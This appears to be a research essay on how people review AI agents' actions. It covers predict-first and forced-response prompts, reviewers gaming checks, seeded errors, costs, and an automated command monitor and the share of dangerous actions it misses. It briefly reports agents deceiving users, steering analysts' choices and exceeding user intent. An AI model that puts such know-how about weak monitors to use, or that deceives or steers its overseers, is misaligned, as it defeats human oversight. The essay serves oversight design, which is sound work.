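Predict-first review carries over least well to AI agents, because reviewers who are less accurate than the agent tend to spoil good actions more often than they fix bad ones. This problem will get worse as agents improve. Reviewers may also notice a problem they can't fix. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the people in those runs noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

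Risk naming is weaker for technical dangers that the reviewer doesn't understand. It should work better for risks that depend on facts the reviewer knows and the agent doesn't, such as how long the company has to keep invoices. Similarly, Agarwal's radiologists were more accurate when they had patient histories, which the AI did not have. The reviewer's advantage may shrink as companies give agents access to more of their records.

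General awareness of danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people review carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but a reviewer who can name a risk from the news may still not look for it in the command on the screen.

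### Reviewing plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. One response would be to have people review plans instead of single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists this among the existing ways to interrupt users less often.

Reviewing a plan is useful because it shows several steps together and lets the reviewer choose between correct approaches before the agent starts work. Reviewers also tend to have opinions about the agent's overall approach. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65 percent said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive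 command.

The rejection rates are weaker evidence, because a plan contains more to disagree with. If a plan involves 16 decisions and the reviewer has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, they will reject about 39 percent of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying more attention to each decision. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes. Somebody who sends a plan back because they want the files in a different folder may not have noticed that it deletes the invoices. If people remove bad ideas at the planning stage, fewer of the later actions will deserve rejection.

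To measure attention, researchers would have to plant comparable errors in plans and in single actions. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in plans, but only for writing tasks. They concluded that asking people to name the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. In their main comparison, however, the people asked to do this did not differ significantly from those who just clicked "Proceed".

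A reviewer who sees only the plan would also miss mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the deletion example, a plan to remove customers who have been inactive for five years would be a good place to ask what else the company might lose. But the reviewer couldn't tell from the plan that the agent would later select customers by the date they joined.

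A forced response at the planning stage could still help with the later actions. If the reviewer predicts that the agent will delete about 6,000 customers, the software could stop the agent if it tries to delete more than 8,000. The reviewer would answer once instead of before every command. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would work only for expectations that people can state in advance. Passi and Singh watched biologists argue about how much of their method to spell out for an agent. Too little detail left the agent to make unsuitable choices, but explaining everything would remove much of the benefit of delegating.

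### What a reviewer needs in order to answer

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team that tests agents on ordinary tasks in a computational biology laboratory. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had produced the numbers.

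This answer would have reassured a reviewer who had predicted the result. Predicting the method would have worked better if the reviewer could see which flies the agent had used.

In another task, the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. Because a walking fly alternates its legs, the two lines should move in opposite directions. This is much like predict-first review, since the researcher knows what a correct graph must look like and can check it in seconds. But the graph would still look right if the agent overlooked that the programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting at zero and one respectively, an error that attaches every label to the wrong video frame.

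Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often provide an approve button without these things, and the person who clicks it then takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organizations that use them to give reviewers time, training and authority. Their cases come from one laboratory and don't test any of these remedies, but they show why adding a question to a poor display may fail, because the reviewer may have no way to find the answer.

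Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognizing when the agent does it badly. They also have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

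Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to give the reviewer's mental needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include predict-first review and short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" They also recommend grouping related actions into one review, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

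Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They seem right that reviewing agents is difficult, but this doesn't establish that doing it makes people worse at it. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, and they report no experiment of their own. Samir Passi co-wrote their paper, the developer interviews and the laboratory study, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

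### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong AI answers because checking takes too much effort for what they expect to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but it did in harder ones, because checking the explanation there was much less work than solving the maze. Overreliance was also lower when explanations were easier to check and when people were paid more for correct answers.

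Applied to a permission prompt, this means that checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when:

extra time to check < chance the action is wrong × chance the check reveals it × time the reviewer would lose

Suppose 1 percent of actions are wrong, a check reveals 80 percent of the mistakes, and each missed mistake would take up 30 minutes of the reviewer's time. Checking an action then saves the reviewer about 14 seconds on average, before subtracting the time the check takes. A reviewer thinking only of their own time would skip a one-minute database query but might look at ten sample customers if that took 12 seconds. The company could lose far more than 30 minutes, but the reviewer doesn't necessarily bear that loss.

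Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions also work by changing how much effort checking takes compared with careless approval. But if a question takes everyone ten seconds to answer, whether or not they check, the extra time needed for checking stays the same. The question changes the difference in effort only if it makes checking easier or careless approval harder. Asking how many of the selected customers have ordered since December 2021 could make careless approval harder, if the software rejects wrong answers. People who click out of habit aren't weighing the effort, but a question might still help by interrupting them.

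Later work on agents suggests that making checking easier does not always make it better. Grunde-McLaughlin, who also worked on the maze studies, and her colleagues designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. The sample was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the false confidence is a reason to measure more than speed. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

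*Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested whether 303 people noticed when an agent was deceiving them, recommends both warnings that interrupt and checks that take little effort. The two could catch different mistakes. A reviewer could quickly spot the wrong date rule in a sample of the selected customers, while a question about other losses could remind them of the invoices.

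## How do reviewers learn to game the protocol, and can it be detected?

Reviewers who must answer a question before every approval will eventually find the quickest answer that unlocks the button. In the customer-deletion example, a reviewer who has to name a risk can type "data loss" for every deletion, or "x" if the software accepts a single letter. With predict-first review, the reviewer can always predict that the agent will do what the user asked, which is usually true. With either protocol, the reviewer can paste the question into a chatbot and paste back its answer.

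Reviewers can start gaming the protocol without meaning to. Someone who typed "might delete too much" after real thought on Monday may have stopped reading by Thursday and be typing it from habit. Most experiments on forced responses last about an hour, which is too short for this habit to form, so the best evidence comes from building sites and hospitals, where people have worked with required checks for years.

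### Checks that people leave out

Hamaguchi watched 70 tasks on an Osaka building site without once seeing the required pointing and calling, and also asked workers there and in Fukushima why they left it out. All of them knew the practice, and about 70 percent had been trained in it. They cited embarrassment less often than nobody around them doing it, being in a hurry, or the job being short. On a five-point scale of how well they kept it up, they rated themselves 2.6 on average, which seems high given that Hamaguchi never saw it done in Osaka.

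Hamaguchi then trained the workers and taught supervisors to praise workers who pointed and called and scold those who didn't. Questionnaires showed no significant improvement. In the one group that Hamaguchi also coached in person, workers pointed and called in about 90 percent of cases six weeks after the training. Two weeks after the experiment ended, Hamaguchi watched from a nearby sidewalk and saw them do so in about 60 percent of cases. That is far better than none in 70, but the workers probably pointed and called more often when they knew Hamaguchi was watching.

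Managers may not know how far practice falls short of the rules. In 2015, Kyoto University Hospital surveyed its department heads. Of the 74 who answered, 58 said they recommended pointing and calling to prevent careless errors. Only 40 of the 66 who answered the next question said that most of their staff did it. Nearly all nursing units reported that most staff complied, compared with 8 of 25 medical departments. These figures are the department heads' own impressions, so actual compliance may well be lower.

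People can also keep up part of a check and drop the part that matters. In an experiment on time pressure, Kajita split pointing and calling into three actions: pointing, speaking, and turning to look properly at the characters. Participants with plenty of time did all three throughout. Those under time pressure kept pointing and speaking to the end, but began to skip the looking in the second half of the task. Kajita suspects that some did this deliberately to save time. This is only one student's experiment, but the actions participants kept doing were the ones a supervisor could most easily see or hear. A hurried reviewer would likewise keep filling in the text box, because the software requires it, but stop reading the command.

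### What doctors type into the box

Many hospitals already use something like a forced response. When a doctor orders a drug that could be dangerous for the patient, the software shows an alert, and the doctor must give a reason to proceed. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million such alerts.

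Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu to override an alert. Two options, "Physician Approved Override" and "No Overridden Reason Selected", made up 81 percent of their choices, and neither explains why the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors could also type an explanation, but they did so for fewer than one override in 200. Of the 13,461 explanations they typed, 68 percent were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

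A doctor who typed nonsense in the box may still have made a good decision. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. The software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, most of them warnings about duplicate drugs. Some of these appeared because a doctor had combined tablets of different strengths to make one dose. Nobody could write a thoughtful reason for each alert. But doctors also overrode 91 percent of the alerts about known drug allergies, and the pharmacists judged only 23 of the 37 they checked to be appropriate. Doctors probably got into the habit of dismissing trivial alerts and then dismissed serious ones too.

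A menu can also supply excuses that sound better than "CCCC". *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* looked at 496 cases in which primary care providers overrode a warning that two drugs might interact. The most common reason, chosen in 44 percent of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". This is a sensible plan if the provider carries it out, but selecting it takes one click whether or not any monitoring follows. The researchers judged about a third of all the overrides inappropriate. Someone approving an agent's command could just as easily promise to check the backups afterward. Software could verify that promise by recording whether the reviewer opened the backups.

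People seem to give more sensible reasons when colleagues can read them. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago gave for ordering opioids, risky drug combinations or doubtful tests. Their reasons went into the patient's record, and if they left the box blank, the record said that no justification was given. They typed something 64 percent of the time, and they used real words. But the alerts in Chicago were much more selective than those in Riyadh, so visibility may not be the only explanation.

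The reasons clinicians gave averaged only 29 characters, or about five words. Some wrote just "anxiety" or "discussed", and versions of "benefits outweigh risk" were common. Three physicians tried to judge from the text whether each decision was appropriate. They had to discuss 70 percent of the reasons before they could agree, and they rated 65 percent as uncertain. A manager skimming reviewers' answers is unlikely to do better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

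### Ticked but not done

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires the operating team to stop at set points and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In the 2009 study that made it famous, complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of operations and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Ontario soon required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

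*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Yet almost all of the province's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations.

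The results are compatible with a fall of up to 20 percent in the odds of death, so they don't rule out a benefit. They also can't show whether the checklist failed or surgical teams weren't really using it. The physician Lucian Leape favored the second explanation, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, describe how such a figure can arise. They watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital, where nurses recorded on a computer whether the team had completed each part of the checklist. The nurses often ticked every box in advance. In one case, they had ticked all the boxes while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Teams rarely held the discussion that should have ended each operation, but the nurses always ticked its boxes.

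The nurses had good reasons for doing this. The hospital's goal was 100 percent completion, and managers questioned nurses about blank boxes. A blank box could come back as an error weeks later, sometimes to a nurse who had not been in the room. "Since by then you won't remember whether it happened, you'll always say 'yes'", one explained. Nurses couldn't make surgeons hold the discussion, and most didn't see answering "no" as a real option, although the form allowed it.

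A forced-response protocol could go wrong in the same way if a company counts how many prompts each reviewer answers and questions those who fall short. Unless reviewers can answer "I didn't check this" without getting into trouble, the company will get a complete record that it can't trust.

Facey's observations come from one hospital, but *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) also found that staff at a children's hospital often failed to carry out individual items. It attributed these failures to how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

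An incomplete record may show what people did more accurately than a complete one. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that at a hospital where the checklist was mandatory, 93 percent of patients' charts contained one, but only 22 percent of charts had every item ticked. Managers could at least see which steps people were skipping. The same paper describes an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99 percent of operations but at the end of only 2 percent. The paper suggests that staff are unsure when to do the final check because no particular event in the patient's care prompts it. A locked approve button avoids this problem, since the reviewer can't continue without answering.

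The paper also cites a study in which patients were less than half as likely to die when the team completed the checklist, while an incomplete checklist made no difference. Some of the reduction in deaths probably comes from the patients rather than the checklist, because a team is more likely to finish a checklist when the patient isn't an emergency.

### A written reason that changed what doctors did

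The strongest evidence that a required reason can work comes from a trial by Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016). Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and similar infections, which antibiotics don't help. In some practices in the trial, doctors who did this had to type a justification that appeared in the patient's record. Over 18 months, their rate of needless prescriptions fell from 23 to 5 percent. In practices that received only education about the guidelines, the rate fell from 24 to 13 percent, so the justification itself probably accounts for about seven percentage points of the improvement.

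Two likely reasons doctors didn't type "CCCC" are that their colleagues could see what they wrote and that the question appeared only when they were about to do something the researchers wanted to discourage. A doctor who didn't prescribe had nothing to write, so the easiest response was also the right one. With permission prompts, the easiest way to avoid a question is to reject the command, which is usually wrong when 99 percent of commands are fine. Requiring reasons only for actions a company prefers its agents to avoid, such as deleting from a live database, would be closer to what the trial tested.

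The researchers went back a year after the trial ended. Healio (2017) gives the rates of needless prescriptions:

| What the practices had received | At the end of the trial | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggestions of other treatments | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Required justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with the best-performing doctors | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Without the prompt, the justification group's advantage over the education group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6. Doctors who had been emailed comparisons with their peers kept more than half of their advantage. *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) suggests that these doctors had come to see careful prescribing as part of who they were, while the justification group had depended on the prompt.

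This suggests that a company shouldn't expect a few months of answering questions to turn careless reviewers into careful ones. It isn't an argument against forced responses, because the company can leave the prompt switched on.

Written reasons also helped in *Think Before You Accept*, where students who had to justify their decisions got better at telling flawed writing suggestions from sound ones, without rejecting more of the sound ones. However, each student saw only eight suggestions, half of them flawed. Few people would settle on a stock phrase that quickly, and a reviewer of an agent's commands might go days without seeing a flawed one. The students who wrote reasons also took longer to decide than those who only ticked a box, and the extra time may have helped as much as the writing.

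### Reasons borrowed from the agent

A reviewer can also write a relevant, sincere and detailed reason that contains none of their own judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to find out whether an advice program for farms had worked and whether it should continue. The analysts made four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, the agent made the best honest case for one option, chosen by a coin flip the analysts didn't know about.

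The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if it had no influence. That is as if the agent had settled 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts had split evenly on the rest. When they later had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

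Nobody made a mistake by following the agent, because both options were reasonable and it isn't wrong to be persuaded by a good argument. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. This weakness hardly matters because the main effect is so large.

A coin flip had settled most of the analysts' choices, but the reasons they gave were about the right subject and probably sounded expert, and many of the analysts seem to have believed them. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with these reasons, which is a serious problem for any company that plans to judge reviewers by what they write. Predict-first review avoids this problem.

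No one appears to have measured how often reviewers have a chatbot write their answers. This would be harder to detect than a stock answer like "data loss", because the chatbot's answer would fit the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did, so a reviewer who secretly consulted a capable AI might catch more than a reviewer who made an honest effort alone. But the company could get a second AI's opinion directly, without paying a reviewer to pass it on, and it would lose whatever the reviewer knows that the chatbot doesn't.

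### Why accuracy rewards the careless reviewer

The obvious way to detect careless predictions is to score them. Suppose reviewers have to say whether each of an agent's actions is right or wrong, and the agent is right 99 percent of the time. One reviewer reads nothing and always answers "right". Another reads carefully, catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly objects to 3 percent of the good actions. Over 1,000 actions, they get these results:

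| | Always answers "right" | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Good actions wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct answers, out of 1,000 | 990 | 968 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97% |

The careless reviewer gets the higher accuracy score. A company that rewarded accuracy would therefore be paying people not to read, and any reviewer who realized this would have a good reason to stop reading. At these rates, careful reading produces higher accuracy only if the agent is wrong more than about 3.6 percent of the time, so accuracy will become a worse way to score reviewers as agents improve.

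A better score measures the two kinds of mistake separately. One simple version is the percentage of errors caught minus the percentage of good actions wrongly flagged. The careful reviewer scores 80 − 3 = 77 and the careless one scores 0 − 0 = 0. A reviewer who objects to everything also scores 0 (100 − 100), and one who objects at random scores 0 on average.

To calculate this score, the company has to know which actions were wrong. Real errors are rare, and the company may take months to discover the ones everybody missed, if it ever does.

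### Seeded errors

Airports solve this problem with software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the item was a test. Supervisors then know how many of these fake threats each screener found.

The dangerous command in Anthropic's tester study was a seeded error of the same kind, and a company could plant errors in the same way. But each tester was given only one, so the study produced a precise rate for the group and almost no information about any one person.

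It takes many seeded errors to estimate one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the estimate is 60 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent. A reviewer whose true rate is 26 percent would catch six or more about one time in 40, and one whose true rate is 88 percent would catch six or fewer about as often. With 60 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 50 and 70 percent. But a reviewer who answers 50 prompts a day, one in 100 of them seeded, would need 200 working days to see 100 seeded errors.

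Ten seeded errors are therefore too few to rank reviewers. If one person catches nine and another six, the difference could easily be luck. This also makes it hard to copy the peer comparisons that worked so well in the antibiotic trial, because a monthly table of who caught the most errors would be mainly noise.

Ten seeded errors are enough, though, to identify a reviewer who has stopped looking. If the pass mark is five, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors on average would fail less than one time in 100, and one who catches only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, would pass less than one time in 100. A company that mainly wants to know whether its reviewers are reading the commands at all could find out with 20 days of seeded errors.

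The result depends on the planted errors resembling those that agents really make. If the planted commands are all as crude as deleting the whole database, reviewers can learn to glance for those and approve everything else. A subtler error would be to select customers by the date they joined instead of the date of their last order. If a company also uses an automated check, it should plant errors that the check misses, since only a person could stop those. Anthropic's automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and its testers caught only 6 of those 116.

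Reviewers who use a chatbot would catch many of the errors that anyone could find by reading the command. To detect chatbot use, some seeded errors should depend on facts that reviewers know but no chatbot has seen, such as a promise the company made to a customer last week.

Seeded errors can test reviewers' answers as well as their decisions. If the planted mistake is that the agent selected the wrong customers, "data loss" is a poor answer even if the reviewer rejects the command. Seeded errors also make bad commands less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect a little. But a reviewer who has just rejected a test still needs to see the agent's real command, and one who has seen several tests may assume that the next alarming command is also a test. The safest design would make rejection the right response to every command that looks like a test.

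### Varied questions

A question is harder to answer from habit when the answer keeps changing, as a pilot's takeoff speeds do, or when the question itself changes. A review tool could choose at random between several questions about a command, such as which database it affects, how many records it changes, or how many of the selected customers have ordered this year. If the software has the correct answers, it can reject wrong ones, which would stop a reviewer who guesses among four options three times in four on average.

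Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps reviewers reading for long. People may learn to find the one fact they're asked about and ignore the rest of the screen, much as most of Haga's students pointed at a triangle without noticing the gap in it. Such questions are better for checking whether reviewers are awake than whether they have thought about what could go wrong.

Open questions about risk have no set answer for software to check, but a colleague can test whether a reviewer is using stock phrases. The colleague reads one of the reviewer's answers and five commands from the same week, then guesses which command the answer was about. If the colleague is right only about one time in five, the reviewer's answers contain nothing specific. If all five commands were deletions, "data loss" would fail this test, while "selects by join date, so might include active customers" would pass.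 An answer copied from the agent or written by a chatbot would also pass, so passing doesn't prove that an answer is good.

### Audits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. It also recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree, because otherwise they can avoid writing by agreeing.

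Rechecking approved actions at random is inefficient when the agent is usually right. In the earlier example of passive approval, 9 of 979 approved commands were wrong, so an auditor who rechecked 100 of them would have only about a 60 percent chance of finding a mistake. The other 99 or so approvals would be correct whether or not the reviewer had read the commands.

An auditor could learn more by asking the reviewer, on the day of the review, what a command changed and what they looked at before approving it, then comparing the answers with the software's record of what they opened. An honest reviewer will forget some details, so the auditor should look for a pattern over several commands. Waiting for weeks, as the hospital in Facey's study did, encourages people to say they did whatever the rule required.

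The effect of audits may also fade after they stop, as the effect of Hamaguchi's coaching partly did within two weeks. A few unannounced checks every week would probably work better than a thorough inspection once a year.

### Response times

Software can easily record how long a reviewer takes. People read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so a reviewer who approves a 60-word prompt in three seconds has not read all of it. A 200-character answer that appears all at once came from somewhere else, though perhaps from the reviewer's own notes.

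Reviewers can get faster without becoming careless. In Kajita's experiment, people without time pressure also sped up as they got used to the task, and they still did every part of the check. Comparing a reviewer's times across different commands is more informative. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a command that lists files and four seconds on a 40-line script that changes the customer database is probably not reading the script.

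A long response time does very little to prove that the reviewer was careful, because they may have been answering email. Response times are also the easiest of these measures to fake once people know that they count, since a reviewer can simply wait before clicking. A company would do better to use unusual times to decide which approvals to audit than to set a minimum time.

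## What do the protocols cost, and when are they worth it?

The main cost of a forced response is the reviewer's time, which a company pays for on every action, although nearly all of the actions would have been fine without the response. Some of the best measurements of this cost come from hospitals that make doctors confirm who the patient is before ordering a drug or test.

### Seconds per order, hours per mistake

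A doctor with the wrong record open can easily order a drug for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) counted these mistakes by searching for orders that someone cancelled and quickly placed again for a different patient. The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A third group ordered as usual.

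Over about 900,000 ordering sessions, the click lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and typing lowered them by 40 percent. So in daily work, a forced response did better than a click, at least against slips. But the staff were checking their own choice of patient, which had one right answer, rather than judging somebody else's plan.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that typing took 6.6 seconds per session. It also describes a similar system at another hospital, which added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system well. Staff could copy the answers from the patient's details on the screen behind the question, so they could pass the check even with the wrong patient's record open.

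Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five New York emergency departments where doctors had to confirm the patient's identity in a box that stayed locked for 2.5 seconds. Doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each confirmation. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent immediately and were still about 25 percent lower two years later. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the rate fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders and that the confirmations added 2.1 minutes per shift. Because so few orders were wrong, preventing one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 43 shifts' worth of confirmations.

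If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the hospital paid $225 for each wrong-patient order it prevented. That seems cheap for preventing a mistake that could give someone the wrong drug, but the researchers could count only mistakes that doctors had corrected themselves within minutes, most of which presumably hurt nobody. The box probably also prevented some mistakes that nobody would have noticed, but the researchers couldn't measure how many.

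Hospitals have also reduced these mistakes without taking any time from doctors. One newborn unit added the mother's first name to babies' names, changing "Babygirl Jackson" to "Wendysgirl Jackson", for example, and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.5 million orders, found fewer mistakes when the record showed the patient's photograph. Neither study randomly assigned patients, so other differences could explain some of the improvement. Still, a company worried that agents will delete data from the wrong database should probably give its test and live databases very different names before it requires anyone to type those names.

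Predict-first review takes longer than restating a name, because the reviewer has to work out part of the task. Looking at the AI's answer afterward adds less time when it matches the prediction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI agreed with people's first decision, they took about half as long to make their second as when it disagreed. With an agent that is usually right, most of the extra time would therefore come from making the prediction.

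### Fatigue, dislike and unequal benefit

Sudo and Kiyohara had the workers who tripled their pointing and calling in the Japanese drug factory rate their tiredness each day from 0 to 100. Mental fatigue rose by 3.9 points, eye fatigue by 2.9 and arm fatigue by 2.4. These are small increases from averages of 37 to 45, and the pointing may not have caused all of them, since everyone did the tripled period second. Sudo and Kiyohara note that workplaces tend to keep adding things to point at, and suggest dropping a less important one when adding another. A company could do the same with its list of actions that need an answer.

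People may also dislike the designs that work best. In the experiment with pictures of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted least and least wanted to use. This is a correlation, and the lower trust could partly result from the better performance, because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

The dislike was clearest among people who enjoy demanding thinking. They rated their wish to use the system at 3.44 out of 5 with a forcing design and 3.75 without one. People who enjoy such thinking less gave ratings of 3.86 and 3.73, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing may also help the first group more than the second, though the evidence is weak. If so, the reviewers least inclined to think hard about a command will benefit least from forced responses.

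Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter designs for people who enjoy thinking less than others do, since these people didn't seem to mind them. They also suggest using the most effective designs only where they are likely to change the decision. A company could use seeded errors, rather than a personality questionnaire, to find out which reviewers need more help.

Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which question to ask. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants thought the what-if question was more helpful than naming the AI's assumptions, but the what-if question led to more overreliance. Naming assumptions did not measurably add to their mental effort.

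### When people switch the review off

Many users already avoid ordinary permission prompts, which take only a moment to answer. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a general-purpose tool such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything. If these are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to allow a mass deletion.

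The 62 percent of users who have skipped all prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands include people who did so only once, so the share who work this way every day is smaller. But more people would presumably turn prompts off if each one took a minute to answer instead of a second.

A forced response can do more harm than good if too many reviewers switch it off. Suppose it raised the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch from the testers' 13.6 percent to 43.6 percent. If nobody switched off the ordinary prompts, the forced response would catch more until about 69 percent of reviewers had switched it off. If it raised the share only to 23.6 percent, the limit would be about 42 percent, which doesn't seem hard to reach. A company can remove the off switch, but some of the people who would have used it will probably type "data loss" instead.

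### A break-even rule

A forced response is worth its cost when:

chance the action is bad × added chance of catching it × loss if it goes ahead > cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad and the forced response adds 30 percentage points to the chance that the reviewer catches it. Answering takes one minute, and the reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, so each answer costs $1.50. The protocol is worth its cost only if a bad action would lose the company more than $1.50 / (0.001 × 0.30), or $5,000. Over 1,000 actions, the company spends $1,500 and stops an average of 0.3 more bad actions.

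The 30 points are an assumption, since nobody has measured the figure for AI agents. Buçinca's forcing designs added 19 points when people chose which ingredient to remove. The result depends heavily on each of the numbers:

| Share of actions that are bad | Added chance of catching one | Time per answer | Loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 points | 1 minute | $5,000 |
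| 1 in 1,000 | 19 points | 1 minute | $7,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 points | 1 minute | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 points | 10 seconds | $830 |
| 1 in 50 | 30 points | 1 minute | $250 |

Asking about fewer actions makes the largest difference to whether a protocol is worth its cost. If a company asks about only the 50 riskiest of 1,000 commands, and the bad one is among them, the loss needed to justify the protocol falls from $5,000 to $250.

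The rule doesn't count the cost of needless rejections. If the question also makes reviewers reject 5 percent more of the good actions, and each needless rejection wastes five minutes, the average cost per action rises from $1.50 to almost $1.88 and the loss needed rises to about $6,250. The rule also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. A company that couldn't survive losing $5 million should be willing to pay more than the rule suggests.

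Losing invoices that the company has to keep for ten years could easily cost more than $5,000, so it's probably worth spending a minute on a question before the customer deletion. It isn't worth asking one before a command that lists files.

### What an automated check can do

A company should also compare the forced response with an automated check, which needs no reviewer for most actions. Anthropic's check uses an AI model to examine an agent's commands before they run. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step then reasons about those flags. As Anthropic first described it, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

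Anthropic has published several tests of the check, some of them on an earlier version:

| Dangerous actions | Share the check missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
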